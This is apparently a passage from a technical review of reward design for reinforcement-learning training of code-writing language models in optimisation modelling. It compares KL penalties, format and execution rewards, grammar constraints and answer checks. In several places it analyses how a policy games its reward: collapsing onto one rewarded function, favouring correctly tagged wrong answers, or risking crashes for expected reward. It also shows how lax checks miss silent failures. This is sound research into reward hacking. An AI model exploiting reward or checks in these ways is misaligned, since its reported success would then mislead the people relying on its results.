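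Other researchers penalise invalid output directly. Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic (2025), in *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*, trained models to repair Python code through short editing commands. A malformed command received a penalty of 0.5, and solving the task received a reward of 1. They also used a KL penalty with β = 0.01 and first taught the commands with 35,223 worked examples, so their results do not isolate the effect of penalising malformed commands.

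Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, used rewards to discourage invalid output, without a KL term in their stated loss. Their policy answered medical questions and lost reward for writing too much before the reasoning tag or for revealing its answer without reasoning. They report better-formatted reasoning and good accuracy. But the rules cover only the faults the researchers anticipated, while a KL penalty can discourage unusual output that nobody thought to list.

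The reward can also include the reference model's probabilities directly, but this may have a very different effect from a KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues gave each function that compiled a reward equal to its probability under the reference model, and gave other functions zero. Eventually every function compiled, but the policy wrote the same one almost all the time. This reward is highest on average when the policy always writes the compilable function that is most probable under the reference model. A KL penalty works against this because it also rewards entropy.

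### Format rewards and exploration

Some researchers avoid format rewards because these may restrict exploration. Pang, Kong and colleagues (2025) give this reason in *Reasoning Curriculum* for rewarding only correctness, and they also omit the KL penalty to encourage exploration. They cite earlier work for the claim about format rewards and do not test it themselves.

The harm could plausibly happen early in training. Suppose that all eight answers to a problem are wrong, but four have the right tags and receive a format reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so GRPO gives the correctly tagged answers an advantage of 1 and the others −1. The policy then becomes more likely to write correctly tagged wrong answers, even if one of the other answers contained more promising reasoning. With a reward for correctness alone, the group would produce no update.

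This effect should fade once nearly every answer has the right format. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so giving all eight answers the same format reward does not change their advantages. Guan and colleagues found that this reward levelled off early, which suggests that any loss of exploration would also occur mainly early in training.

Even a reward for correctness alone requires the output to follow a format, because the checker has to find the answer. Pang and colleagues switched from the Llama base model to its instruction-trained version partly because the base model did not follow instructions reliably, which made answers harder to extract. Leaving out a format reward is easier when the starting model already follows the format.

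Their results also show that skills the reward does not cover can decline. After a stage of RL on mathematics alone, scores on programming and on predicting the results of code were lower than before. Later training on mixed tasks reversed this. None of their runs used a KL penalty, so it is unclear whether one would have prevented the decline.

### What each check can catch

Grammar-constrained decoding prevents some errors while the model is writing. At each position, a parser lists the tokens that could continue a valid program, and the decoder gives every other token a probability of zero. The model cannot write a mismatched bracket, for example. Unlike a reward, the grammar works the same way on new problems as on the training problems.

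The table shows how four kinds of check apply to errors from optimisation modelling, including the faulty device and delivery programs described earlier. The grammar is assumed to cover both the tags and ordinary Python.

| Error | Grammar | Format reward | Execution reward | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing code tag | Prevents it | Detects it | Usually detects it | Usually detects it |
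| Mismatched bracket | Prevents it | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Gurobi variable compared with zero inside the objective | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Irrelevant constraint that leaves no solution | Misses it | Misses it | Depends on the rule | Detects it |
| Irrelevant constraint that changes the answer | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |
| Missing constraint that does not change the answer | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

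The third row is the crash in the factory problem. The comparison is valid Python, so a Python grammar would allow it. A stricter modelling language could ban such comparisons from objectives, but it might also rule out useful formulations. A grammar of this kind cannot check whether a constraint belongs in the problem.

Syntax errors may also be a small share of the errors. Rainone and colleagues collected faulty solutions to short Python exercises from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Of these, 2.6 per cent had syntax errors, 81.2 per cent failed their unit tests, and 10.4 per cent used an undefined name or the wrong number or type of arguments. The proportions could be very different for solver code, where the commands are less familiar.

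An answer check would catch every failure in the table that an execution reward catches. But an execution reward also distinguishes a wrong program that runs from one that crashes. An answer check alone would score both as zero, so on a problem that the policy never solves, training would do nothing to discourage the crash. This matters most on hard problems, where Chen and colleagues found most of their failures.

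Wrong formulations that run without errors are harder to remove. *Draft-and-Audit Reinforcement Learning for Optimization Modeling* calls them "silent modeling failures". In its method, the policy writes a draft and revises it against a list of criteria, but the reward comes only from running the final program. A missing constraint that leaves the answer unchanged could go uncorrected here too.

The answer check must also be strict. Guan and colleagues required very close agreement in training but accepted an error of up to 5 per cent in their tests. In the factory problem, where the right answer is 37,000 yuan, the 5 per cent rule would accept both wrong answers described earlier, 35,200 and 38,620.

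### Why rewarding execution may not be enough

A reward for valid output does not always fully replace the KL penalty. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, removing the penalty lowered the execution rate even though code that ran earned a full point. Shojaee and colleagues also rewarded compilation and still found that the penalty helped. Tan's results are compatible with both, because a reward can greatly improve a poor build rate and still leave room for a penalty to improve it further.

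An execution reward makes a crash expensive, but a policy may still gain by risking one. Suppose it can write a cautious program that runs but gives a wrong answer, or an ambitious program that is correct with probability p and otherwise crashes. If running earns e points and a correct answer earns 2 more, the ambitious program has the higher average reward when

p · (e + 2) > e, or p > e / (e + 2)

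Chen and colleagues used e = 1 in the first stage, so attempting the ambitious program raises the expected reward whenever it is correct more than a third of the time. The policy could therefore gain reward even if almost two thirds of such programs crashed. With e = 4, they would need to be correct more than two thirds of the time.

This could explain why the policy kept writing risky code during training. It would not explain the test results by itself, because the policy without a penalty earned a lower average reward in testing than the one with the full penalty. Risky code would have had to increase the average reward on the training problems but reduce it on harder ones.

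Raising e has its own cost, because it makes trivial programs more attractive, like the one-line functions in Korbak and colleagues' experiment.

The reward also works best where failures are frequent in training, while the penalty works best where failures are too rare for the reward to correct but the reference model's behavior is reliable.

After training, users can also run a program and ask for another if it crashes. A second attempt would reduce a failure rate of 27 per cent to about 7 per cent if failures were independent, but they tend to cluster on hard problems, and error messages may not help much. In Tan's training logs, only 14 of 558 episodes that failed at first later produced a verified program. Verification is a much stricter test than running without a crash, so retries might succeed more often with solver code. They would still fail on any problem where the policy keeps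 using the same faulty command.
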